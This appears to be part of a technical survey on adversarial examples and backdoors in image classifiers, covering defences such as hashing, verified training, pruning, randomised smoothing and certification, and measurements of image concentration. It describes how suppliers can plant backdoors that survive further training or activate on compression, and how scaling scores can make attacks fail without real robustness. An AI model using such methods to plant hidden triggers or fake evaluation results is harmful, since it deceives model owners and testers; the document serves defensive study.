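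Image classification differs greatly from the cases the theorems cover. Photographs aren't spread evenly through a ball or a cube, and nobody knows a formula that gives the label of one photograph from the labels of others. A straight line from one photograph through another consists mostly of blends and distortions, and accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee accuracy on those. Even the best CIFAR-10 classifiers, at 99.5% accuracy, make about three times as many errors as the majority-vote example allows. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and leave open whether common kinds of real data have a suitable structure.

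### Fingerprints and verified training

An owner with a trustworthy copy of the model has a much simpler option, hashing, which Tyukin and colleagues recommend. Hashing turns a file of any length into a short code, and with a cryptographic hash, changing even one weight almost certainly changes the code. If the code matches the one the owner recorded from a trusted source, nobody has altered the weights since. This check detects even stealth attacks that no realistic validation set would reveal.

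This defence is useless if the supplier is the attacker, because the recorded code then belongs to the tampered model. The owner must also keep the code away from anyone who can edit the model, which may be difficult if the attacker is on the development team.

The owner can guard against a dishonest supplier by demanding proof that the training followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) discuss cryptographic methods by which a supplier can prove that it ran a given program on given data. A supplier can plant their white-box backdoors by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the proof has to cover these too. The owner could provide the random numbers, or the supplier could prove that it drew them properly. Several servers could also generate them together, each committing to its own random bits before seeing the others'. The combined bits are then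 random as long as one server is honest.

A proof of correct training takes considerably more work to produce than the training itself. More seriously, the client must already know which program and data to use. That is realistic for a client who only needs computing power, but a bank that hires a company for its expertise has no agreed procedure to check. The proof also doesn't help if the agreed data contain poisoned examples.

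### Narrower layers and fewer spare neurons

Tyukin and colleagues also suggest ways developers can make a model harder to tamper with before sharing it. Developers can replace wide layers with a longer series of narrower ones that computes the same function, because the attacker's guarantee weakens when the feature space has fewer dimensions. They can also prune neurons that contribute little, starting with those whose outgoing weights are smallest in total, because an attacker could overwrite such neurons without visible damage.

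These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, since a precise enough trigger can work in any number of dimensions and even narrow layers often have a spare neuron. The researchers removed neurons only one at a time, so their results don't show that all the apparently spare neurons can be removed together. Deleting every neuron that is inactive on ordinary inputs would remove a simple single-unit attack, but not a mechanism built into a neuron that the model needs.

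Compressing a model can even activate a backdoor. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, trained classifiers to behave normally until someone compresses their weights. One CIFAR-10 network gave the attacker's label to 10.1% of pictures with a white square in the corner, about the rate expected if the square had no effect, since a tenth of the pictures belong to that class. After the researchers replaced the last layer's weight matrix, which had rank 10, with a rank-8 approximation, the square worked on 96.2% of pictures, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.1%. Earlier researchers had built backdoors that are activated by pruning or rounding the weights. Tests on the original model would miss all of these backdoors, so an owner has to test the compressed version as well.

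### How far the weights must move

Evans and Tanner also calculate how large a change to the weights must be before it can change an answer. For a given input, let g be the lead of the correct class, meaning the difference between its score and the next highest. Let L be a limit on how fast the scores can change, so that moving the weights by a Euclidean distance c moves the list of scores by at most L × c. Any change to the weights that alters the label must then have a size of at least

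g / (√2·L).

The √2 comes from the smallest change in the scores that closes the lead, which is to lower one score by g/2 and raise the other by g/2. If only the last layer changes, L is the length of the input's feature vector, and a change of size g/(√2L) is just enough to produce a tie. With a lead of 2 and a feature vector of length 10, that size is 0.14.

Evans and Tanner also give an exact formula for earlier layers. It works backwards from the desired scores to the change needed in that layer's output, which requires the later layers to be invertible near that point. The general bound does not require invertibility and covers changes to several layers at once.

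Evans and Tanner tested the bound on one input to a network with a backdoor that pruning activates. The lead was 2.55 and L was about 564, so no change smaller than 0.0032 could alter the label. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a change of 0.0020, which was within the safe range. The label changed at 17% pruning, when the change was 0.0914, nearly 30 times the bound. The guarantee was therefore very cautious for this input. It was also not fully rigorous, because they estimated L from the network's behaviour near its original weights, and a proof requires a limit that holds all the way to the altered weights.

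The guarantee covers one input at a time and requires the owner to know how much the weights have changed. It suits compression, where the owner has both versions of the model. It offers little protection against a stealth attacker, who can make larger changes and use a trigger the owner doesn't know. It offers no protection against a supplier whose backdoor works without compression.

### Training the model further

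Many owners turn to a supplier because they can't train a model from scratch. Training the delivered model for a few more rounds would take less computation, and might seem likely to disrupt a hidden mechanism.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors survive any amount of such training. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a tiny change in that weight would affect the loss. In most versions of their signature-based backdoor, the part that checks signatures has no effect on the output unless the input carries a valid signature. The weights in that part therefore have a gradient of zero on all the owner's data and do not change, while the rest of the network trains normally.

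They also show how to freeze an entire network that gives yes-or-no answers. The supplier places three copies of the network side by side and adds a unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can affect at most one of the three votes, so the majority stays the same, and small changes to the voting unit don't change the output either. Every gradient is therefore zero, and training has no effect. The resulting network is about three times the size of the original and one layer deeper.

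An owner would probably notice that training had changed nothing, so the signature backdoor seems the more practical threat. The proof covers only losses calculated from the network's outputs, but many training programs also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which could eventually damage a frozen mechanism. The 2022 paper leaves open whether white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training.

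### Adding noise when the model runs

The owner can also run the model on several noisy copies of each input and average the outputs. This is a form of randomised smoothing, which can certify robustness to small perturbations. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that two inputs much closer together than the noise level then get nearly the same output, however the model was tampered with. A trigger that differs only slightly from an ordinary input therefore loses its effect. The averaged model is about as accurate as the original if the true labels and the data distribution vary smoothly enough, and the owner can test its accuracy. The number of runs needed per input doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

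This defence works only if the trigger's perturbation stays below a certain size. A supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The supplier can also protect the signature with an error-correcting code, so that the model can still decode it despite the noise. Stronger noise would block larger triggers but also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

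Adding noise can also fail when the attacker doesn't perturb the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud classifier from a company that keeps a secret whitelist. The classifier could approve the returns of people on the list, along with all very similar returns. Averaging over nearby inputs would then give the same corrupt answer, and a short list would barely affect accuracy. Their method avoids this problem because it runs the model on inputs from the whole population, most of them far from the one in question.

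The table compares how well the remedies work against an attacker who alters a finished model, one who trains the model, and one who can only perturb its inputs.

| Remedy | Alters a finished model | Trains the model | Only perturbs inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out answers from random inputs | Works if the true labels have a suitable form | Works under the same condition | The linear and polynomial methods work under the same condition |
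| Comparing a hash with a trusted copy | Reveals any later change to the weights | No protection | No protection |
| Verified training with honest random numbers | No protection after training ends | Works if the client specifies the program and has clean data | No protection |
| Pruning and narrower layers | Makes some attacks harder if done beforehand | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Limit on the smallest harmful weight change | Rules out small harmful changes, for known inputs only | Can show that mild compression is safe for a known input | No protection |
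| Further ordinary training | No guarantee | Some backdoors provably survive | No guarantee |
| Noise when the model runs | Works if the trigger is a small enough perturbation | Works under the same condition | Works against small enough perturbations, with some loss of accuracy |

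## Do real images meet the assumptions of the theorems?

The theorems showing that adversarial examples are unavoidable assume that data spread widely through the input space. Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier requires nearly the opposite, with at least one class packed into a tiny volume. We can't work out mathematically which description fits photographs, so several groups have tried to measure it.

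### Searching for the set that grows least

One of the existence theorems starts from a classifier's ordinary mistakes and shows that, in a concentrated space, nearly every input is close to one. To find out whether photographs form such a space, we need to know how fast a set of mistakes grows when we enlarge it. Define

h(α, e) = the smallest probability that the e-expansion of a set can have, if the set itself holds at least α.

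If a classifier mislabels a share α of inputs, at least a share h(α, e) of all inputs lie within distance e of a mislabelled one. If h(0.05, e) were close to 1 for photographs, an attacker could make any classifier with a 5% error rate mislabel almost any photograph by changing it by at most e. If h(0.05, e) were only slightly above 0.05, a classifier with the same error rate could leave few correctly labelled photographs open to such an attack.

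Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs or can check every possible set, so Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, replaced the distribution with a sample of images and searched only sets of a simple shape. They also tried sets defined by a neural network, but the results did not generalize to new images.

For perturbations measured in the maximum norm, one way to choose the set of mistakes is to draw boxes around dense clusters of images and count everything outside the boxes as a mistake. This keeps the mistakes away from most of the data. On CIFAR-10, with 40 boxes and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the set outside the boxes held 5.9% of the test images. Expanding the set to include every point within the perturbation limit raised that share to 18.1%.

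A better search might find a set that grows less, so the method can rule out, but cannot confirm, that concentration forces a classifier to be vulnerable.

Two years later, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found such sets with a better search, described in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They searched among half-spaces, each of which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces are the slowest-growing sets for the standard normal distribution with Euclidean distance, and the distance from a picture to a half-space has an exact formula.

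For example, a half-space might contain all pictures whose average colour value is above some level. Changing each value by up to 8/255 can move that average by at most 0.031, so the expansion adds only pictures whose average is no more than 0.031 below the level. If pictures vary widely in brightness, few fall in that range and the set grows slowly. Prescott and colleagues looked for slow-growing half-spaces by starting from the directions in which the images vary most.

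They first tried the method on normally distributed data with 784 dimensions, where the right answer is known. A set that holds half the data should grow to 84.13% when every value can change by one standard deviation. The half-space they found grew to 84.18%, while every set the 2019 method found grew to cover all the data.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The sets held between 5% and 6% of the test images before they were enlarged.

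| Perturbation limit | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share after expansion, boxes (2019) | 8.1% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 28.8% |
| Share after expansion, half-spaces (2021) | 5.3% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 7.3% |

At 8/255, concentration alone would therefore allow a classifier with an error rate of about 5% to fail on as few as 6.3% of pictures under attack. The top classifier on RobustBench fails on at least 26.3%, so concentration explains very little of its weakness.

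In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated that the lowest possible failure rate on attacked MNIST handwritten digits was 8.3%. They compared this with an adversarially trained network that failed on 10.7%, which suggested that the network was nearly as robust as it could be. The half-space search also lowered this estimate, to about 1.8% for a similar error rate.

### A classifier that nobody may be able to train

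Both the 18.1% and the 6.3% describe an imaginary classifier, not a trained network. This classifier gives wrong labels inside the chosen set and true labels everywhere else. To build it, someone would have to know the true label of every possible picture outside that set. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to learn such a classifier from data.

The estimates also count an attack only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the altered picture, so they show only how much harm its existing mistakes must cause.

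The half-space search also ignores the labels, so it may put the mistakes in unlikely places. Zhang and Evans (2021) illustrate this in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* with two normally distributed clusters, one for each class. In this example, the slowest-growing set of mistakes is at the far edge of one cluster, away from the other class, where almost any sensible classifier would be right.

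Zhang and Evans wanted the imaginary classifier to make more realistic mistakes, so they used a collection of labels that people had given to the CIFAR-10 test pictures. They define a picture's *label uncertainty* as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

A picture officially labelled a cat has an uncertainty of 0.7 if 60% of people call it a cat and 30% call it a dog. The average uncertainty is below 0.1 for all test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that leading robust classifiers got wrong. Zhang and Evans therefore searched only for sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

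For a classifier with an error rate of at least 8%, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from 90% to about 82%. The best classifier trained by then reached 66%, and RobustBench's top entry is still well below 82%. But the limit is unproven. Zhang and Evans went back to a search based on boxes, which had missed much better sets in 2019, so a better search could raise it again.

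Ambiguous pictures also account for only a small part of the failures. When Zhang and Evans let one robust classifier skip the 2% of pictures with the most uncertain labels, its accuracy under attack rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) measures the limit on generated images instead, and also reports a large gap between the theoretical limit and the best robust classifiers. It concludes that the inevitability results, such as Fawzi and colleagues' theorem about image generators, do not apply to real images. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, because the measurements were on generated images.

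### How tightly image classes are packed

The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues assumes a limit on the density of each class, and the concentration estimates don't measure that density. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by estimating how much of the cube an image class occupies and how this changes with image size.

They used three collections:

- VegSeed, 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes;
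- Food-30, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes;
- ResynthDB, 17,411 artificial images, which the classifier has to sort by which of ten image generators made them.

They shrank the same high-resolution pictures to several sizes, so the number of dimensions changed while the subject stayed the same.

To measure how localised a class is, they put the smallest possible box around its images, with the sides of the box aligned to the directions in which the images vary. From the volume of the box in n dimensions, they calculated

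λ = −ln(volume) / n.

The volume is then exp(−λn), the same form as in the definition of a localised distribution. The geometric mean of the box's sides is exp(−λ), so λ also measures their typical length.

| Average λ over classes | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

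For VegSeed, the mean side fell from 0.45 at the smallest size to 0.05 at the largest. Even at 32 × 32, a class with λ = 0.80 fits in a box of volume about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, while the cube has volume 1.

A class packed this tightly must have an enormous density somewhere, which makes the cube theorem useless for explaining real attacks. With λ = 0.80, the theorem guarantees nothing until the typical change in each colour value reaches about 129 of the 255 steps, while real attacks succeed with changes of only a few steps.

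The estimates of λ are rough. A box in n dimensions has a volume above zero only if there are more than n images. A 96 × 96 picture has 27,648 values, one per dimension, but VegSeed has only 300 images per class. The researchers therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping, filtering and otherwise altering the originals.

With so few images per dimension, a sample underestimates how widely the images spread in some directions. If the images were independent and normally distributed, this error would add about 0.4 to λ at the largest size and 0.03 at the smallest, much less than the measured rises of 1.4 to 2.1. The error could be larger for altered copies of the same few hundred pictures, but it would have to be very large for the images to meet the theorem's assumptions.

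A class can fit tightly in a box and still lie close to other classes. A box around a sample of the whole VegSeed collection had a λ of 2.31 at 96 × 96, not far below the 2.91 for single classes. Most of the localisation is therefore common to all the pictures, probably because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The condition that Pal and colleagues proved sufficient for robustness also requires a gap between classes, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check for real images.

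### Larger pictures are easier to attack

If tighter packing made robust classification easier in practice, larger pictures should be harder to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the reverse.

They trained 192 networks on pictures of 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels, which have between 12,288 and 480,000 values. They used four designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pre-trained network that links images to text. They trained each design in the ordinary way and with three defences (adversarial training, JPEG compression and removing noise from the input).

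Each network was tested by searching for the smallest change that would alter its label for each picture it had classified correctly. The table gives the distortion that was enough for 90% of these pictures, for the most robust network at each size. The unit is the typical change per colour value (the root mean square), in steps out of 255. In the rows marked "chosen label", the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, and the figures are averages over the possible labels.

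| Collection and attack | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, any wrong label | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| VegSeed, chosen label | 12.9 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Food-30, any wrong label | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Food-30, chosen label | 8.5 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| ResynthDB, any wrong label | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| ResynthDB, chosen label | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

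The change needed to produce any wrong label shrank by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7 from the smallest pictures to the largest. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every size. All 16 combinations of design and defence also became easier to attack on Food-30 each time the pictures got larger.

As resolution rises, image classes therefore become more localised and fit the assumptions of the cube theorem less well, yet attacks become easier. The theorem predicts this trend, but the data don't meet its conditions, so something else must be causing it.

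Whether attacks become easier also depends on how we measure the size of the change. For Food-30, the total Euclidean length of the change rose from 2.0 to 5.2, because it was spread over 39 times as many values. But the length of the pictures grew about sixfold, so the change shrank relative to the picture. The change per value is probably the better guide to what a person looking at the picture would notice.

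### Choosing the wrong label

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label has fewer points to aim for. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. If the classifier gives every label at least a share V of the cube's volume, the attacker needs to go further by only about

√(ln(1/V) / π),

which is 1.2 for V = 0.01. This extra length doesn't grow with dimension, whereas a fixed change per value has a total length proportional to √n. The relative cost of choosing the label therefore shrinks towards zero.

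In the experiments, attacks that chose the label needed a change about 1.9 times as large at 64 × 64 as attacks that didn't. At 400 × 400 the ratio was down to 1.5 for VegSeed and 1.6 for Food-30, but for ResynthDB it fell and then rose to about 2.0. The absolute gap in mean squared change narrowed at every step in all three collections, partly because all the changes became smaller.

The theorem probably doesn't explain the narrowing, because it depends on the same density limit that the measurements of λ contradict. On Food-30, the extra Euclidean length also rose from about 1.7 to 3.2, but under the theorem it would have stayed constant.

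The hardest label matters more to a practical attacker than the average. At 400 × 400, reaching the hardest label took a change 1.8 to 2.5 times as large as the one needed when any wrong label would do. No pair of starting and target classes was out of reach in practice.

### The set of inputs a network accepts

The measurements so far describe the pictures, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* looks for the cause in the network. The researchers consider all the inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with a confidence above 0.9, and call this set the network's *perceptual manifold*. They argue that the set for "cat" has far more dimensions than the set of pictures that people would recognise as cats. If it reaches into almost every part of the input space, every picture of a dog or an aeroplane must be close to it.

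To sample the set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident that it sees a cat. They estimate the set's dimension in two ways. The *participation ratio* uses the variances v₁, v₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. The second method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than m times as far away as the first is m^(−d), so the two distances become nearly equal as d grows. This method gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

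| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs accepted by an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Inputs accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |

For an ordinary ImageNet network, the one on RobustBench with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The figures for CLIP were similar, even when the researchers replaced the description of a scene with a meaningless string of letters.

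Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a set with a lower dimension, although nobody had trained them to reduce it. Their sets were also further from random noise. For most networks, the sampled "cats" and "horses" looked like noise to a person. Recognisable animals appeared only in samples from robust networks, for the classes with the lowest dimensions. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, these were horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

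These figures show a strong association but are weaker evidence about the cause. If a network is more than 90% confident about a picture, it stays that confident after any sufficiently small change, in any direction. Strictly speaking, the set of such pictures therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. The same is true of the pictures people would call cats. The participation ratio describes how the samples spread out, and the comparison is between everything a network accepts and the photographs people happen to take.

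The samples also start as noise, which already varies in every direction. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's, so the search probably moved those pictures very little before the network became confident. This confirms how fragile the network is, but it also means the dimension and the distance from noise partly measure the same thing.

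The researchers support the causal claim with a model in which the set is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, four times the length of a change of 8/255 in every value. High dimension alone therefore does not bring the set close enough for a typical attack. A more direct test would be to train a network to have a low-dimensional set, without using adversarial examples, and check whether it became more robust.

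### Data, network design or training

The remaining possible causes are the data, the design of the networks and the way people train them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not choose among these explanations.

Higher resolution can't by itself rule out a robust classifier. A classifier for 256 × 256 pictures can replace every 4 × 4 block of pixels with its average and pass the result to a network trained on 64 × 64 pictures. Averaging never increases the typical change per value, so the combined classifier tolerates at least as large a change per value as the small network does, though it may be less accurate than a network that uses the fine detail. The extra weakness of the larger networks must come from how they use the additional values.

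Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace this weakness to how networks begin training. Developers usually set the first weights at random, with a typical size proportional to 1/√n for a unit with n inputs, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. In the linear explanation, the attacker's total shift was n × e times the average size of a weight. With weights of this size, the shift grows in proportion to e√n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds for a wide range of untrained networks, however their layers are arranged.

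To see whether the √n growth in sensitivity survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 × 32 to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels, which adds values but no information. The networks had the same number of parameters and the same accuracy at each size, but their sensitivity to small changes still grew in proportion to √n. The pictures' content can't explain this, because it was the same at every size.

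Strong adversarial training removed the effect, much as it did for the enlarged digits of Shafahi and colleagues, so the cause is not a permanent part of the network's design. But accuracy began to fall at about the point where the effect disappeared, and the attacks were tiny, at most 0.08% of the pixel range.

Growth in proportion to √n would make the tolerated change per value about six times smaller in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' 400 × 400 pictures than in their 64 × 64 ones. The four ordinarily trained networks came fairly close on Food-30, where the tolerated change shrank by factors of 2.6 to 5.3. On ResynthDB it shrank by factors of 2.9 to 11.5. The faster declines there may reflect the data, since small traces left by an image generator could be both useful for the task and easy to alter.

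The CLIP classifier also suggests that the network's input size isn't the whole explanation. It resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before passing it to the pre-trained part, which the researchers left unchanged. On Food-30, the change needed to fool the ordinarily trained version still fell from 0.51 to 0.20 of a step as the amount of detail in the pictures and the number of values the attacker controlled changed.

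Adversarial training did not remove the trend in these experiments, perhaps because of how the researchers applied it. Their training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If these are Euclidean lengths, as is usual for this attack, training never included a change longer than 2. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 400 × 400 image, alters each value less than a sixth as much as it would in a 64 × 64 image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept the limit per value the same at every image size.

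To separate the three explanations, researchers could make two versions of the same photographs at each size, one with the real detail and one made by enlarging the smallest picture by copying pixels. They would train the same designs on both, with and without adversarial training, and keep the perturbation limit per value constant. If robustness fell equally in both versions as size increased, the extra detail would not be the cause. If it fell only in the detailed version, the cause would be the finer features of the data. If adversarial training removed the fall without a change in design, that would suggest training was the cause. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues came close to this experiment, but they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures and shrank ImageNet pictures, so they never compared the two versions on the same photographs.

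## What a test of a classifier can and cannot establish

A classifier's owner can test it for weaknesses without knowing what causes them. The tests range from counting errors on ordinary data to mathematical proof, and passing one may be no evidence that the classifier would pass another.

### Accuracy on ordinary data

Suppose a classifier labels M new inputs without a mistake. If its true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^M. That chance is below 5% whenever p is more than about 3/M, so the classifier's owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/M. For 10,000 inputs, the limit is 0.03%. To show an error rate below one in a million, the owner would need about three million labelled inputs.

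The calculation assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive in use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail: a new X-ray machine can change the format or look of the images. The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test inputs to choose the classifier. If a developer tries 1,000 classifiers on the same 10,000 inputs and keeps one that makes no mistakes, the limit rises to about 0.1%, because there were 1,000 chances of a lucky result.

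Even when both assumptions hold, the limit covers only ordinary inputs. A stealth attacker's trigger may never occur among them, and then the wrong answer on it adds nothing to the error rate. The same is true of adversarial examples that never arise by accident, so a classifier with an error rate of zero could still have both weaknesses.

### Random noise

The same formula applies to noisy copies of a single picture. If 2,000 copies all keep the label, the owner can be 95% confident that noise of that kind and strength changes the label at most 0.15% of the time. This bound describes average stability. It does not set a minimum distance to the decision boundary, because in high dimension small noise almost never crosses even a very close boundary.

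### Attacks

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered picture and see the wrong label. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the limit, or the attack may have missed it.

A developer can easily make an attack fail without making the classifier any safer. Suppose the developer multiplies all of a network's final scores by 1,000. The order of the scores doesn't change, so every label stays the same and the decision boundary doesn't move. But the network's confidence in its answer now rounds to exactly 100% for nearly every picture, and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. An attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in, so the measured robust accuracy would be close to the clean accuracy even if the true robust accuracy were zero.

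Mistakes in the code can have a similar effect. Bastounis and colleagues cite SABRE, a published defence that Nicholas Carlini broke in 2024 by fixing one line of code. They also report his view that defences published at leading conferences have been surprisingly easy to overcome.

AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, guards against some of these failures by combining different methods:

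- one attack follows the gradient of the usual loss and adjusts its own step size;
- another does the same with a measure that doesn't change when someone rescales the scores;
- a third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary;
- the last alters random square patches and looks only at the resulting scores, so it needs no gradient.

AutoAttack dates from 2020 and was still the leaderboard's standard in 2026. Because its four attacks are fixed and public, a developer can end up with a defence that resists them but not others. Researchers therefore also design attacks for particular defences, and one such attack lowered the score of a leading CIFAR-10 model by two points.

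A tester can catch some broken attacks by raising the perturbation limit. If every colour value may change by half its range, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey square. The classifier gives that square only one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy at this limit can't exceed 10%. An attack that leaves 40% of pictures correctly labelled at this limit has therefore missed some adversarial examples.

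### Certifying an averaged classifier

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change a classifier's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain one with randomised smoothing, which replaces the original classifier f with an averaged classifier g. For each picture, g gives the label that f is most likely to give when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value in the picture.

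Suppose f gives the label A to a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half. Then g also answers A, and no perturbation shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change that answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 99% it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius R is 0.58.

The certificate follows from how far an attacker must move the picture, and the cloud of noisy copies with it, before fewer than half the copies get the label A. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a given p, this distance is shortest when f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's path. That boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the picture, and the share of copies labelled A falls to one half when the picture reaches it. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so the certificate holds for a network of any size or design.

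Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the owner estimates it by running f on many noisy copies. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the owner can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Larger radii soon require far more copies, even if every copy gets the same label.

| Radius to certify | Noisy copies needed if all agree (99.9% confidence) |
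|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | about 300 |
| 3σ | about 5,100 |
| 4σ | about 220,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

Increasing σ takes less computation than drawing more copies, but f then has to classify much noisier pictures. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet pictures and certified the averaged classifiers on 500 test pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that g labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

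| σ | Clean accuracy | Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

These perturbations are small for pictures with 150,528 values. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. A change of 4/255 in every value, the usual limit for ImageNet in the maximum norm, has a Euclidean length of 6.1. Certifying that length with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 1.6, and clean accuracy had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.

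The certificate applies only to g, so an owner who certifies g and then runs f to save time has no guarantee. On ImageNet, each certificate took 110 seconds, while a label without one took 0.15 seconds, using 100 noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports producing certificates nearly ten times as fast, using a calculation based on a local linear approximation of the network.

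The system gives no answer when the vote is too close, which is more common with fewer copies. This happened on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause it by changing a picture until the vote is nearly even.

*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable for critical uses because up to one certificate in 1,000 may be false, and that reducing this risk takes many more copies. But if all 100,000 copies agree, an owner can reduce the chance of a false certificate to one in a billion without adding copies, by certifying a radius of 3.5σ instead of 3.8σ. Keeping the full radius takes only three times as many copies.

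### Does smoothing need exponentially many samples?

Sutton and colleagues claim that certification with random noise needs exponentially many samples. This is right if the aim is to certify the original classifier with short noise. In their example, a picture with 3,072 values lies 0.05 from a flat boundary. Normally distributed noise with a typical length of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.0018 in each value. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, smoothing certifies a radius of only 0.007. Certifying the full 0.05 would take more than 10¹⁶⁹ copies.

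But smoothing normally uses much longer noise. With σ = 0.25, the noise has a typical length of 14, and 42% of the noisy copies land on the other side of the boundary. The owner then only has to estimate a share close to one half, as in an opinion poll. About 10,000 copies are usually enough to certify a radius of 0.04, and the number of copies needed doesn't depend on the dimension.

For a flat boundary, Cohen and colleagues show that f and g always give the same answer, so the certificate also covers f. In general it doesn't, because f can give a wrong answer right next to a picture, in a region so small that it hardly affects the vote. Smoothing outvotes that region without detecting it. The objection of Sutton and colleagues therefore applies to anyone who uses noise to search for weaknesses in f, but not to an owner who deploys g.

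High dimension can still be a problem for smoothing if a long noise vector makes the pictures unrecognisable. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies √n by four, and averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels removes three quarters of the noise, so σ can also be four times as large. The change per value that smoothing can certify then stays the same rather than improving, and the ImageNet results show how much certifying it already reduces accuracy.

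### Proofs about the network itself

Exact verification checks the original network and uses no random samples. Each ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that varies linearly. Once we know which units are on, the whole network is a linear function, and finding its worst case within the perturbation limit is easy. Verification is difficult because 50 undecided units could have 2⁵⁰ combinations of on and off.

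Most leading tools avoid checking every combination. They calculate a lower bound, valid for every permitted perturbation, on the correct class's lead over the other classes. If the bound is above zero, no permitted perturbation can change the label. If not, the tools split the problem into two cases, one with a particular unit on and one with it off, and calculate a bound for each. They continue until they have proved every case, found an adversarial example or run out of time.

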